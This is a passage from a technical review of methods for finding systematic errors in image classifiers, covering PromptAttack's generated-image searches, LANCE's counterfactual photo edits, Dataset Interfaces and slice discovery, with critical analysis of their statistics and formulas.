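Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct class and *L* a loss, which is larger when the model's output fits the correct class less well. PromptAttack uses one minus the probability of the correct class, so an image of a minivan to which the model assigns a 90% probability of "minivan" has a loss of 0.1. Metzen and colleagues then subtract the baseline risk, which is the average loss that a classifier given the true probability of every class would still have. Subgroups with a large difference are candidates for systematic errors. To search for a particular wrong answer, PromptAttack uses the probability of that target label as the score.

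Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, so the method makes four approximations. It averages over a batch of images instead of all possible images. It uses generated images because photographs of rare subgroups are scarce and seldom labeled for weather or viewpoint. It names the class in the prompt along with the conditions, which supplies the correct answer but limits each search to one class. Finally, Metzen and colleagues treat the baseline risk as zero, which is reasonable only if the classes don't overlap anywhere in the domain, so that a minivan in any of the listed conditions is still clearly a minivan.

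The generator may produce invalid images, such as a minivan in the wrong surroundings, a truck instead of a minivan, or something that resembles no real photograph. These can distort the results, so the program uses the median loss of the batch instead of the mean. Suppose 13 of 16 images show proper minivans with a loss of 0.05 each, and three show trucks with a loss of 0.95 each. The mean is 0.22, which looks like a weakness, while the median is 0.05. In a batch of 16, the median stays within the range of the valid images' losses as long as no more than seven images are invalid. If most of the batch is invalid, the median is wrong too, and Metzen and colleagues concede that there is no reliable way to detect this without a person checking the images.

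The median also hides failures that affect a minority of images. For example, a ResNet-50 called a fly a bee in under 1% of generated images, an error that would not show up in the median. A model could fail on 30% of a subgroup and still get a good score if it was confident and correct on the rest. PromptAttack therefore looks for conditions that shift the model's output on a typical image of the subgroup. This suits the paper's strict definition of a systematic error but not a search for rare, serious mistakes.

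### Covering combinations without testing all of them

The number of subgroups multiplies with every new dimension. To limit how many must be tested, PromptAttack borrows combinatorial testing, which software engineers use to check programs with many settings. The tester covers every combination of a smaller number of values, such as every pair, instead of every complete combination.

In the car example, a set of tests that covers all pairs has to include each of the 25 pairings of a colour with a background. One test contains only one such pairing, so at least 25 tests are necessary, and 25 are enough if the car types rotate through the grid. Those 25 tests would catch a failure on all red vans, or on all cars in forests that are red. A failure confined to red vans in forests is another matter, because the 25 tests contain only a quarter of the 100 complete combinations. (Metzen and colleagues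 had no need of the shortcut here and tested all 100.)

PromptAttack needed combinatorial testing for minivans because that domain has 18,720 subgroups. They combine four viewpoints, four sizes, 13 colours, six kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, counting neutral values that leave a condition unspecified. PromptAttack covered every combination of values from any three of these dimensions with 1,230 prompts. This is close to the minimum of 1,170, the number of combinations of colour, weather and background. At 16 images per prompt, it needed 19,680 images, compared with about 300,000 for the full domain.

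Using fewer prompts makes it harder to separate the effects of individual conditions. There are 1,230 prompts for 1,170 combinations of colour, weather and background, so nearly every combination appears in exactly one prompt, with one viewpoint and one size. If an orange minivan in a snowy forest scores badly, the ranking cannot show whether its small size or the rear view contributed.

Tests that cover the inputs can also miss many failures. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested models that answer written questions about photographs. They degraded the photographs in five ways and the wording of the questions in five ways, at four strengths each, which gives 400 joint conditions per question. Because they ran all 400, they could calculate what a smaller set of tests would have missed. For each of two Qwen models, they took the questions it answered correctly under each change alone but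 incorrectly under some combination. Sets of 25 tests covering all pairs found 53% of these questions for one model and 57% for the other. That is only moderately better than a random choice of 25 (43% and 44%) and worse than starting with the strongest degradations (65% and 68%). An order based on where other models had failed did best, at about 80% for both. These percentages do not carry over to PromptAttack, which covers triples and judges each one on 16 images.

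### Whether the images match the list

A coverage guarantee for prompts is of little use if the images don't follow the prompts. Metzen and colleagues checked this on the 100 subgroups of cars. They generated 40,000 images from prompts that named a colour, type and background, using every combination equally often, and another 40,000 from the prompt "An image of a car." They used CLIP to estimate which subgroup each image belonged to. Perfectly even coverage would put 1% of the images in each subgroup.

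The 95% confidence interval for every subgroup's share was entirely above 0.5% with the detailed prompts. With the plain prompt, the upper end of the interval for the rarest subgroup was below 0.01%, which is about what one would expect if it never appeared in 40,000 images. For the detailed prompts, CLIP's top prediction matched the requested subgroup about 89% of the time on average and at least 85% in every subgroup. The other 11% may be mistakes by the generator or by CLIP. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also processes its prompts with CLIP's text network, so CLIP is not an entirely independent check.

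A second experiment tested whether PromptAttack could find an error whose location was already known. Real classifiers do not come with a list of their weaknesses, and training a new one with a deliberate flaw is expensive and does not always produce the intended flaw. Metzen and colleagues planted errors in a CLIP classifier without any training. The classifier chose between "car" and "truck" by comparing an image with a sentence for each. To make it fail on, say, red vans in forests, they added three "poisonous" sentences, one for red cars, one for cars in forests and one for vans, and took the lowest of the three matching scores. That lowest score is high only if the image matches all three sentences. They turned it into a third probability and counted it towards "truck":

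$$\text{answer "truck" if}\quad P(\text{truck}) + P(\text{poison}) > P(\text{car})$$

They did this for 20 randomly chosen combinations and recorded where PromptAttack ranked the planted subgroup among the 100. With good settings, the planted subgroup ranked at or near the top. Using 16 images per subgroup worked almost as well as using more. Five denoising steps worked nearly as well as 20, although the images looked much worse. Multiplying the weight of the word "car" in the prompt by 1.5 helped, probably because the generator drew cars more reliably. Higher weights produced artefacts.

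This test favors the method because the planted errors lie exactly along the listed dimensions and are described in almost the same words as the search prompts. It therefore measures whether the generator draws what the prompt specifies and whether the ranking works. It doesn't show how often real weaknesses fall along dimensions that an engineer would think to list. It also doesn't test the combinatorial shortcut, since the program tried all 100 subgroups.

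The version of Stable Diffusion made the largest difference. Version 1.5 did far better than the newer 2.0 and 2.1 base models, in which the colour of the car leaked into the background and vans came out partly white whatever colour the prompt specified. Researchers call this a failure of attribute binding, in which the generator draws the right properties but attaches them to the wrong things.

Later generators follow prompts more closely, but their images can be less varied. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025 by training classifiers on their images and testing the classifiers on photographs. When prompts gave only the class name, accuracy fell as the generators became newer. The newer generators' images were less varied and were easier for classifiers trained on photographs, though longer prompts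 restored some of the variety. Easy images would cause a search like PromptAttack to miss failures, although the paper did not test this. Researchers also still use older generators. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) produces driving tests with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 retrained on road scenes.

*ORCA* (Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that image generators still attach attributes to the wrong objects, even with additional text networks designed to prevent it. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey by Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2025), reports that generators that handle negation, counting or spatial relations accurately one at a time fail badly when a prompt combines them. This is awkward for PromptAttack, because it was built to test the combinations that generators handle worst. *FailureAtlas* maps Stable Diffusion 1.5's own failures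 with at most two attributes per object, so its map does not cover PromptAttack's prompts, which have up to five conditions.

### Orange minivans in the snow

Metzen and colleagues ran the minivan search on five classifiers trained on ImageNet: VGG16 (an older convolutional network), ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B (a more recent convolutional network) and two vision transformers. They looked for confusions with eleven other vehicles and left out the classes closest to minivans. On a neutral prompt, all five models were very confident that the images showed minivans. For the target label "snowplow", the search returned these subgroups:

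| Tested model | Subgroup with the highest "snowplow" score | Median probability of "snowplow" |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | small, orange, from the rear, snowy forest | 0.317 |
| ViT-L/32 | small, orange, from the rear, snowy forest | 0.285 |
| ViT-B/16 | small, orange, from the rear, snowy forest | 0.275 |
| ResNet-50 | large, black, centre view, snowy street | 0.187 |
| ConvNeXt-B | huge, purple, from the front, snowy field | 0.129 |

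The highest of 1,230 noisy scores will always be somewhat exaggerated, and an odd batch of 16 images could have caused errors in several models at once, so the larger follow-up batches are more convincing. VGG16 classified 25% of the orange minivans as snowplows, while ConvNeXt-B did so for only 1%. ViT-B/16 made the same error on 300 of 1,000 images. Metzen and colleagues take ConvNeXt-B's correct answers as indirect evidence that the images do show minivans. This argument also matters in tests of driving systems.

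Other wrong answers had other triggers. ResNet-50's strongest subgroup for "police van" was a large green minivan in front of a house in "lightning", with a median probability of 0.323. For "pickup", four of the five models had the same strongest prompt, a front view with "sunny people" behind the vehicle. (The paper also lists scores averaged over the models, but for five of the six classes these repeat ConvNeXt-B's values exactly, so they are probably a mistake.)

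The snowplow error seems to require several conditions at once. Metzen and colleagues started from a rear view of a minivan. When they changed the size, colour, weather or background separately, ViT-B/16 consistently answered "minivan". When they changed all four together, it answered "snowplow" for 30% of the images. They also applied a functional analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation in scores is due to each dimension or set of dimensions. For "snowplow", it took at least three dimensions to account for most of the variation. This second result is harder to trust than the first because most combinations of colour, weather and background appear in only one prompt, which makes their joint effect hard to separate from chance. Neither result establishes that all four changes are necessary.

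Tests that change one factor at a time can't show this. ViT-B/16 would have passed both parts of a benchmark that varied the weather and then the colour. Wan and Wang found the same pattern with a different method. Of the questions that the two Qwen models answered correctly under each change alone, the models got 26% and 29% wrong under at least one combination of changes, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions.

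Metzen and colleagues suggest that the errors occur because snowplows appear in snowy forests more often than minivans do, snowplows are more often orange, and a rear view hides the absence of a plow. The first two are plausible guesses about the training data. The third fits the images less well, because the misclassified images from this prompt include both side and rear views, and a side view should show that there is no plow.

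### Sixteen photographs

To check the result on real images, Metzen and colleagues used CLIP to find the photographs that best matched the orange minivan prompt in LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images. They filtered the matches by hand and kept 16. ResNet-50 and VGG16 each classified eight of the 16 as snowplows, and ConvNeXt-B classified six as snowplows.

So the error does occur on photographs. But ConvNeXt-B failed on 1% of the generated images and 38% of the photographs (6 of 16), a difference that chance cannot explain. If the true rate were 1%, six or more failures in 16 would happen less than once in 100 million trials. Sixteen images are too few to estimate the rate on such photographs precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 65%.

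The way the photographs were chosen may account for part of the gap. CLIP returned the closest matches to the prompt, probably the most orange vehicles in the deepest snow, whereas a batch of generated images includes milder cases. CLIP may also rank vehicles that look like snowplows higher. An orange municipal van with a light on its roof matches the prompt well, and a person filtering by hand might keep it as a kind of minivan. There was also no comparison group of ordinary minivans, or of orange minivans on dry roads, picked from LAION-5B in the same way. Without one, it is unclear how much of the 38% is due to the combination of conditions and how much to minivans in web photographs being hard to classify in general.

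The generated images may also be too easy to classify, as Imagen's flies and crayfish were for the ResNet-50 that Wiles and colleagues tested. If Stable Diffusion draws clean, typical minivans even when the prompt adds snow and orange paint, a strong classifier will recognize them but have more trouble with a real van half hidden behind a snowbank.

On either explanation, a failure rate of 1% on generated images is no reason to think that ConvNeXt-B handles such scenes well. The results on photographs also cast doubt on the comparison between models. VGG16 failed 25 times as often as ConvNeXt-B on generated images, but on photographs it failed eight times and ConvNeXt-B failed six times. An engineer who chose ConvNeXt-B because of the results on generated images might gain much less than expected.

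### A search over descriptions of people

Metzen and colleagues also used PromptAttack to look for a failure like one from 2015, when Google's photo app labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas. They tested two MLP-Mixer image classifiers trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet whose classes include "homo" and "ape". The domain combined age, gender, geographic region, hair and background into 12,150 subgroups, and PromptAttack tested 1,371 of them.

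For the smaller model, Mixer-B/16, the highest-scoring prompt described an old African man with long hair. The model scored "ape" above "homo" in up to 25% of the images from subgroups of this kind. All ten of its highest-scoring prompts described old people, and six described old African men. For the larger model, Mixer-L/16, eight of the top ten prompts described Arab women, most of them young, and the scores were lower overall. In other subgroups, both models gave "ape" a probability well under 0.1%.

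Metzen and colleagues calculated the 25% by comparing only the scores for "homo" and "ape". Other classes may have scored higher than both, so in normal use the models might have answered "ape" much less often, or not at all. The generator's images for the worst prompt also closely resembled each other and did not represent old African men with long hair in general, so the weakness probably concerns a narrower group than the prompt describes. This time, they did not check the result on photographs.

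The result is still good evidence that these classifiers need testing on photographs of the groups concerned. The differences between subgroups are very large, and the two models failed on different groups, which would be surprising if the generator's images alone caused the failures. The result is much weaker evidence of how often the classifiers would give a real person an insulting label.

### Listed and open-ended searches

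A list with a weather dimension would have included the snow that the DeepMind pipeline missed in its search on Persian cats. PromptAttack's search was also cheap, with 19,680 images for minivans compared with 1.4 million to measure a single baseline rate for flies. (The comparison flatters PromptAttack a little, since it looks for common failures and the DeepMind researchers chose rare ones.)

However, PromptAttack can find only failures under conditions that somebody listed, and nobody is likely to list a crayfish in a net. The minivan domain has no dimension for damage, roof racks or objects in front of the vehicle, so the search would report nothing about them however badly the models did. The generated images also don't always show the listed conditions. Many misclassified images from the "sunny people" prompt contained no people, and for "lightning" Stable Diffusion mostly generated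 images with good lighting. The software would still record both conditions as covered, so an engineer could approve a model for thunderstorms based on images of well-lit streets.

Metzen and colleagues regard the two kinds of search as complementary, which seems right. An open-ended search could suggest dimensions for the list, and PromptAttack could then test them in combination. Newer open-ended methods go further than captioning. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent with tools for generating images from prompts, editing them and measuring a classifier's confidence on the resulting images.

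Gannamaneni and colleagues kept the expert list and dropped the generator, because generated images may differ from real ones in ways that bias the test. CLIP labels existing photographs along the listed dimensions, and a search program looks for combinations with high error rates. CLIP's labels are often wrong, however, and this dilutes the errors. If half the people labelled "wearing a hat" have no hat, the measured rate is an average of the two groups. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this with

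$$e_{\text{true}} = \frac{q_0\, e_1 - (1-q_1)\, e_0}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

where *e*₁ and *e*₀ are the measured error rates with and without the label, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the shares of correct labels in the two groups, estimated by hand from 60 samples per attribute. With *e*₁ = 30%, *e*₀ = 5%, *q*₁ = 0.5 and *q*₀ = 1, the corrected rate is 55%. The formula assumes that the tested model is no more likely to fail on the images CLIP mislabels, which their own experiments show is not always true.

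The researchers tested PromptAttack on a vision transformer that had to recognise a person in 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. The model was right 94.4% of the time, but by the dataset's own labels it failed on 69% of women wearing hats, often answering "artifact". CLIP's labels alone gave a failure rate of 38% for this group, which the correction raised to 61%. The test used no generated images, so flaws in such images can't explain the failures. But the method needs enough existing photographs of each combination, such as an orange minivan in a snowy forest, and the researchers limited the search to pairs of conditions.

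Boreiko and Metzen, who also worked on PromptAttack, joined Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen to try to control the generated images more tightly. In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023), they asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a blue sports car at a given angle on a grey background. It got the angle wrong, cut off parts of the car and mixed up the colours. Their pipeline therefore starts with a photograph of a car, cuts the car out, and uses separate models to recolour it, rotate it and paint a new background around it. They tested object detectors, which have to locate things in an image as well as name them. One detector labelled a purple coupé on a foggy street a suitcase in all 16 images. After they turned the car by ten degrees, from −80° to −70°, it labelled it a car in all 16. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Identification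 of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024), places two cars in a scene. Hiding slightly more of a partly covered blue car reduced one detector's probability for "car" from 32% to 0%. A list with only "front", "side" and "rear" as viewpoints is far too coarse to find errors like these, and listing every ten degrees would multiply the number of combinations again.

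## LANCE: editing real photographs one attribute at a time

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) also starts from photographs, but nobody has to list the conditions first. A captioner describes a test photograph, a language model changes one element of the description, and a diffusion model edits the photograph to match. The tested model then classifies both versions. LANCE is short for "language-guided counterfactual images". A counterfactual image shows what a photograph would have looked like if only one thing in it had been different.

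Editing a photograph gives a more controlled comparison than generating pictures from scratch, where flies on flowers may also differ from other flies in size, pose or lighting. If the tested model recognises the original photograph but fails on the edited copy, something in the edit caused the failure. It may not have been the attribute changed in the caption, because the editor may have altered other parts of the image too.

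### Changing the caption

One example is a photograph of a dog sled, which a ResNet-50 classifies correctly. BLIP-2, a captioning model, generates a caption of at least 20 words that describes the dogs as huskies.

A language model then rewrites the caption. Prabhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo produce about 600 example edits and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-7B, a smaller model. It makes five kinds of edit, shown here for a caption about a hockey puck on a wooden table:

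| Element | Example of an edit |
|---|---|
| Subject | a basketball instead of the hockey puck |
| Object | a marble table instead of the wooden one |
| Adjective | a rustic hockey puck |
| Image style | a painting of a hockey puck |
| Background | in a busy hockey arena |

For the dog sled, the model changed the subject, and the huskies became schnauzers.

Some edits make the label wrong. For example, "hockey puck" is one of the classes in the test, and a picture whose puck has been replaced with a basketball should no longer have that label. A filter therefore compares the new words with the class name and discards the edit if their meanings are too similar. It also discards edits whose new words barely differ from the old ones. The edit to "schnauzer" passes because a sled pulled by schnauzers is still a dog sled.

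In a hand check of 500 edits, the filter caught 98.4% of those it should have removed. It missed cases like an edit that changed a typewriter to a painting in a photograph labelled "space bar". Neither word resembles "space bar", but the edit made the label wrong because paintings don't have space bars.

### Changing the photograph

The editor now has to replace the huskies and leave the rest of the scene alone. Giving Stable Diffusion the new caption isn't enough. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) shows that changing one word of a prompt often produces a completely different picture, even from the same starting static.

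Their solution, prompt-to-prompt editing, uses the way a diffusion model reads its prompt. At each denoising step, the network calculates how much each small region of the picture should draw on each word:

$$M = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

*Q* holds a list of *d* numbers describing each region, and *K* holds a list of *d* numbers describing each word. *M*ᵢⱼ is the weight of word *j* in region *i*, and the weights in each region add up to 1. For each region, the network uses these weights to average another set of numbers for the words, *V*. The weights for one word form a map of where that word applies, and in the early steps these maps largely determine the layout of the picture.

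Prompt-to-prompt runs the generator on the old and new prompts in parallel, starting from the same static. In the early steps, it copies the old run's maps over the new run's but keeps the new *V*. The regions that drew on "husky" now draw on "schnauzer", and the layout stays the same. When Hertz and colleagues changed "bicycle" to "car", copying no maps produced an entirely different scene, while copying them at every step still produced a bicycle.

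The method was not designed for causal tests. In one demonstration, changing a lemon cake to a pumpkin cake also turns the lemons in the background into pumpkins. Hertz and colleagues consider the background well preserved, but anyone testing how a classifier responds to the cake would have to treat the new pumpkins as a second change.

Prompt-to-prompt also needs the noise from which the picture was generated, and a photograph has none. Running the generator backwards can turn the photograph into noise, but each step adds a small error, and the guidance weight then magnifies these errors. At Stable Diffusion's usual weight of 7.5, the program takes 7.5 times the prompted noise estimate minus 6.5 times the unprompted one, and the regenerated picture can differ visibly from the photograph.

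Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, correct for this. They run the generator backwards with a weight of 1 and record every intermediate state, *z*\*. Then they run it forwards with a weight of 7.5. At each step *t*, they adjust the numbers that stand for the empty prompt, ∅ₜ, to bring the result as close as possible to the recorded state:

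$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\ \big\|\, z^{*}_{t-1} - z_{t-1}(\bar z_t,\ \varnothing_t,\ C)\,\big\|_2^2$$

Here *z̄*ₜ is the current state and *C* is the caption in numerical form. The method corrects the errors by adjusting the empty prompt, or "null text", and leaves the caption and the network unchanged. A user can therefore still edit the caption in ordinary words and reuse one inversion for any number of edits. *Negative Prompt Inversion* (2025) reports visually equivalent results with inversion that is more than 30 times faster.

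LANCE combines the two techniques in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It copies the word maps and also the weights between regions of the picture. Changing the background requires less of this copying than changing an adjective, so LANCE tries six settings, from 40% to 90% of the steps, and uses a quality filter to choose among them.

### A filter with the wrong sign

The quality filter relies on CLIP. It takes the change from the original photograph **x** to the edited one **x′**, and the change from the original caption *c* to the edited one *c′*, and checks whether they point in the same direction. The formula that Prabhu and colleagues print for the score is equivalent to

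$$\phi = 1-\cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here *u* is the difference between CLIP's lists of numbers for the two images, *v* is the difference between its lists for the two captions, and θ is the angle between *u* and *v*. LANCE keeps an edit if φ is greater than a threshold of 0.2.

The formula and the algorithm are inconsistent. If the picture changes exactly as the caption does, the cosine is 1, φ is 0, and the program discards the edit. If the picture changes in an unrelated way, φ is 1 and the program keeps the edit.

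The formula is probably the mistake. The paper cites *StyleGAN-NADA* (2021) for the measure, but that method uses it as a loss, which training minimizes. *A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (2023) gives the loss in the same "one minus" form. For the threshold, the paper cites *InstructPix2Pix* (2022), where a low score means that the edit did too little. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), a survey, defines the score as the cosine alone. The Hoffman Lab at Georgia Tech, which develops LANCE, also says its code borrows techniques from InstructPix2Pix. The program therefore most likely keeps edits with a cosine above 0.2, although this is inferred from the citations and not from the filter's code. Following the printed formula would discard the best edits.

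Two other tests don't depend on the sign. CLIP has to score the edited picture as closer to the new caption than to the old one, and the original and edited pictures must have a similarity of at least 0.7. Even with the right sign, the directional score is a rough guide to whether an edit left the rest of the picture unchanged. *Preserve or Modify* (2025) criticises it for judging every edit against the difference between the two texts, regardless of how much of the source image the edit should preserve. *EditCLIP* (2025) proposes a replacement and reports that it is closer to human judgement.

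### Accuracy before and after

Prabhu and colleagues tested LANCE on 15 ImageNet classes from Hard ImageNet, a benchmark of classes that models recognise largely by their surroundings. They compared it with two controls. One rebuilds each photograph by inversion without editing it. The other replaces a random word in the caption and edits the photograph to match. These are the top-1 accuracies:

| Test set | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
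|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.86% | 85.42% | 85.42% | 56.25% |
| Rebuilt, no edit | 79.86% | 85.42% | 85.24% | 55.90% |
| Random word changed | 78.81% | 81.91% | 85.79% | 50.13% |
| LANCE | 74.01% | 79.00% | 81.18% | 48.27% |

LANCE lowered accuracy by between 4.2 and 8.0 percentage points. Rebuilding the photographs made almost no difference, so inversion alone doesn't explain the drops.

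LANCE's advantage over random edits is less certain. There are 781 LANCE images, and the percentages for the original photographs and random edits are consistent with sets of 576 and 387 images. With sets this small, the difference between LANCE and random edits is within the range of chance for every model except ConvNeXt, where it is just outside. Random edits lowered top-5 accuracy slightly more than LANCE did for ResNet-50 (3.6 points against 2.9) and CLIP (3.5 against 2.6).

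The drop is also a difference between two averages, not a comparison of each photograph with its own edited copy. Some classes yielded many more usable edits than others. "Swimming cap", for instance, yielded more than "hockey puck", and its edited images were among the hardest for the tested models. When difficult classes supply a larger share of the edited images, the average falls even if the edits have no effect. CLIP's drop, the largest, is even harder to interpret because CLIP also helped select the images.

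Invalid images could account for more of the drop than any of this. Prabhu and colleagues asked 15 people to rate 50 edited images, and the original label was still plausible for 95% of them. The remaining 5% is a high error rate for a test that measures differences of a few points. If the tested model got all of those images wrong, they would account for about four points of ResNet-50's 5.8-point drop and could explain all of ConvNeXt's 4.2-point drop. This is a worst case, since a model can still give the old label to a doubtful picture, and the raters might have doubted some of the original photographs too.

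### Sensitivity by type of edit and by class

Prabhu and colleagues compared types of edit by measuring how much the probability the model assigned to the correct class changed between each photograph and its edited copy. Background edits had the largest effect, followed by changes of style, and ResNet-50 was the most sensitive model. The measure ignores the direction of the change, so a rise from 60% to 90% counts as much as a fall from 60% to 30%. The results therefore show that a model's output depends on the background, but not that a new background makes the output worse.

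To find biases in individual classes, the program groups similar word changes and picks out the groups with the largest average effect. For ResNet-50, these included:

- the colour of the background for "howler monkey"
- the style of the image for "sunglasses"
- the type of vehicle for "seat belt", although the vehicle is barely visible

The 781 images are divided into 15 classes with five groups each, so a group contains about ten images on average, and the largest effects in such small groups tend to be exaggerated. Prabhu and colleagues followed up one of these effects by turning photographs of all 15 classes into paintings, and accuracy fell for every class except "baseball player". This confirms a general weakness with paintings, but a painting differs from a photograph in almost every respect, so this is hardly a change to one attribute.

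Other examples come from single images. ResNet-50 became less confident in the label "seat belt" when the buckle changed from silver to gold, and less confident in "patio" when bicycles replaced the benches. Prabhu and colleagues caution that these effects need checking on more images before anyone calls them biases.

### Did the breed cause the error?

After the edit, ResNet-50 no longer recognised the dog sled. Prabhu and colleagues suggest the reason is that few schnauzers pulled sleds in the training photographs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model's confidence also fell a lot when they replaced the huskies with other popular sled dog breeds.

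The wider result makes a dependence on huskies more plausible, but damage from the editing could also explain it. Redrawing the dogs might blur the harness or deform the sled, whatever the new breed is. Comparison with the rebuilt photographs can't rule this out, because those were never edited. FID measures how far two sets of pictures differ in their overall statistics. It was 13.6 for the rebuilt set and 55.4 for the LANCE set. The intended changes account for part of that increase, but damage may also have contributed.

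Random edits are a better control, and they lower ResNet-50's accuracy by only one point on average. For the dog sled, a control could redraw the dogs as huskies with a different coat. If the model still recognised the sled, damage from redrawing would be an unlikely cause of the original error. Photographs of other breeds pulling sleds would be even better. Even then, changing the breed changes coat, size and ear shape together, so we couldn't tell which one mattered.

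Prabhu and colleagues did not count how often an edit changed more than it should. The closest figure is their raters' average score of 4.5 out of 5 for whether all the changes served the edit, but that average could include a few images with large unintended changes or many with small ones. The raters gave 3.7 for whether the requested change appeared correctly. Background edits, which had the largest measured effect, scored lowest on this question, at 3.3, and sometimes altered the wrong part of the picture.

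Some of the unintended changes follow stereotypes. When "woman" became "lifeguard", the editor also changed the person's apparent gender and made them muscular. When "people" became "athletes", it changed their apparent race. When "woman" became "middle-aged woman" in a photograph labelled "miniskirt", it changed her clothes. Prabhu and colleagues accept that this result is not strictly a counterfactual. Other editors also make unintended changes. *InstructPix2Pix* lists excessive changes among its failures, and *LIME* (2025) shows the editor HIVE changing skin colour as a side effect.

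In response, Prabhu and colleagues inspected all 781 images for ethical problems of this kind and excluded eight. They argue that failures are too rare to confound the results much. That is reasonable for the averages if the raters' 50 images are typical, but less so because the drops are small. It does little to support a claim about one class, which may rest on ten images. The Hoffman Lab plans to add editing within a mask, which would at least confine each change to part of the picture. DILLEMA, a method for testing driving systems, edits images in similar steps and faces the same difficulty.

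### Dataset Interfaces: a new word for each class

Researchers can also keep everything else the same on average, without editing individual photographs. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) generates new pictures from prompts after adapting Stable Diffusion's vocabulary to the way each class looks in ImageNet. It uses textual inversion, which adds an invented word to the vocabulary without changing the generator itself. The program adjusts a list of numbers representing the word over 3,000 steps, so that prompts such as "a photo of a S\*" help the generator remove noise from ImageNet's photographs of the class. The researchers did this for all 1,000 classes and named the result ImageNet\*. A prompt can then put the word in any setting, such as "on the beach".

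Their experiment with plates shows why this matters. When they gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass", a ResNet-50 recognised only 2% of the plates. When they used the learned word for "plate", it recognised 90% of the plates in ordinary pictures and 75% of those in the grass. Most plates in ImageNet have food on them, while Stable Diffusion's plates were almost all empty, with or without grass. When the researchers used the learned word to generate empty plates, accuracy dropped to 6%.

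So the grass accounted for at most 15 points of the drop, and the missing food caused nearly all of the apparent failure. Vendrow and colleagues also photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and the model's answers again suggested that the missing food was the cause. This is stronger causal evidence than LANCE has for the dog sled, because the researchers varied the rival cause separately and checked the result with real photographs. A search that relied on plain prompts would have reported "in the grass" as a severe weakness, with plenty of failed images to support it.

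The learned word captures both the look of an object and whatever usually accompanies its class in ImageNet. This is intentional, since it keeps the usual food on plates in the generated pictures, but it may also make unusual scenes harder to generate. CLIP filters removed pictures that lacked the object or the requested setting, keeping 80.3% of the pictures for "in the grass", 48.3% for "in the rain" and 29.9% for "a person and a" followed by the class.

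Vendrow and colleagues set the filter's threshold for each class so that a fifth of ImageNet's validation photographs would fail. Only 7.4% of the plain generated pictures failed, so by CLIP's measure they are more typical of their class than the real photographs are. This would be expected if the generated pictures were also easier to classify.

The researchers showed paid workers grids of generated pictures, Bing search results, and pictures retrieved from LAION-5B. The workers marked which pictures contained the object and which showed the requested condition. For all five conditions tested, the generated pictures were more likely than Bing's to contain the object and more likely to show the condition. LAION's pictures showed the condition about as often as the generated ones but were more likely to lack the object. So a search for real photographs of a rare subgroup can also return pictures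 that lack the object or the condition.

Vendrow and colleagues then tested many classifiers under 23 conditions, including weather, lighting and colours. "In the water" and "studio lighting" lowered accuracy by similar amounts on average. Classifiers that were more accurate on ordinary pictures were also more accurate on pictures of objects in the water, but their advantage was much smaller under studio lighting. In general, higher accuracy on ordinary pictures helped more with new backgrounds than with new lighting, and the benefit for object attributes such as colour was in between.

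### Later work on counterfactual images

To test a smile classifier, LANCE changes things that should not matter, such as hair colour, and checks whether the answer stays the same. Many counterfactual methods instead start with a different answer, such as "not smiling", and look for a small change to the image that produces it. Here, that would naturally be a change to the lips.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) uses the first approach and tries to prevent unintended changes. It alters the image step by step towards a new answer, penalizing changes to the spurious factors most closely tied to the label. A diffusion model then removes meaningless noise. This should make it clearer which legitimate features the classifier uses. But finding shortcuts requires letting those spurious factors vary, so the penalty could hide the classifier's reliance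 on them.

*Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) is closer to LANCE. It edits attributes of faces, birds and plants, separately and in combination, and records how the classifier's score changes. The researchers also added edited faces to the training data of two classifiers that predict age and gender, and accuracy improved for people with makeup and bangs. This is some evidence that the edits revealed a real weakness, although any extra training images might have helped. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) uses attribute editing to test models that assign a class to every pixel.

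*SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion 3, a much newer generator than LANCE's, and tests its edits on classifiers trained on data with planted correlations. In one training set, most blond people are women and most dark-haired people are men, so a hair-colour classifier can rely on gender. In another, the cancerous tissue samples come from one hospital and the benign samples from another. Because the researchers planted these correlations, they can compare the edits with a known shortcut, which they could not do in LANCE's test because it relied on ImageNet's own correlations.

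## HiBug2 and AdaVision: describing failures found in real photographs

Researchers can avoid the flaws of generated and edited pictures by starting from photographs that the tested model gets wrong and looking for what those photographs have in common. They call this slice discovery, where a "slice" is a subgroup. Because the photographs are real and usually come with labels that people have checked, a wrong answer is more likely to be a real mistake. The groups still need descriptions in words, which come mostly from CLIP or a language model.

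### Grouping the mistakes, then naming the groups

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use CLIP for both steps. Their method assumes that the photographs fall into a fixed number of groups. Each group has its own region in CLIP's space, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of answers from the tested model. The program looks for the groups that make the data most probable, by maximising

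$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j} P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

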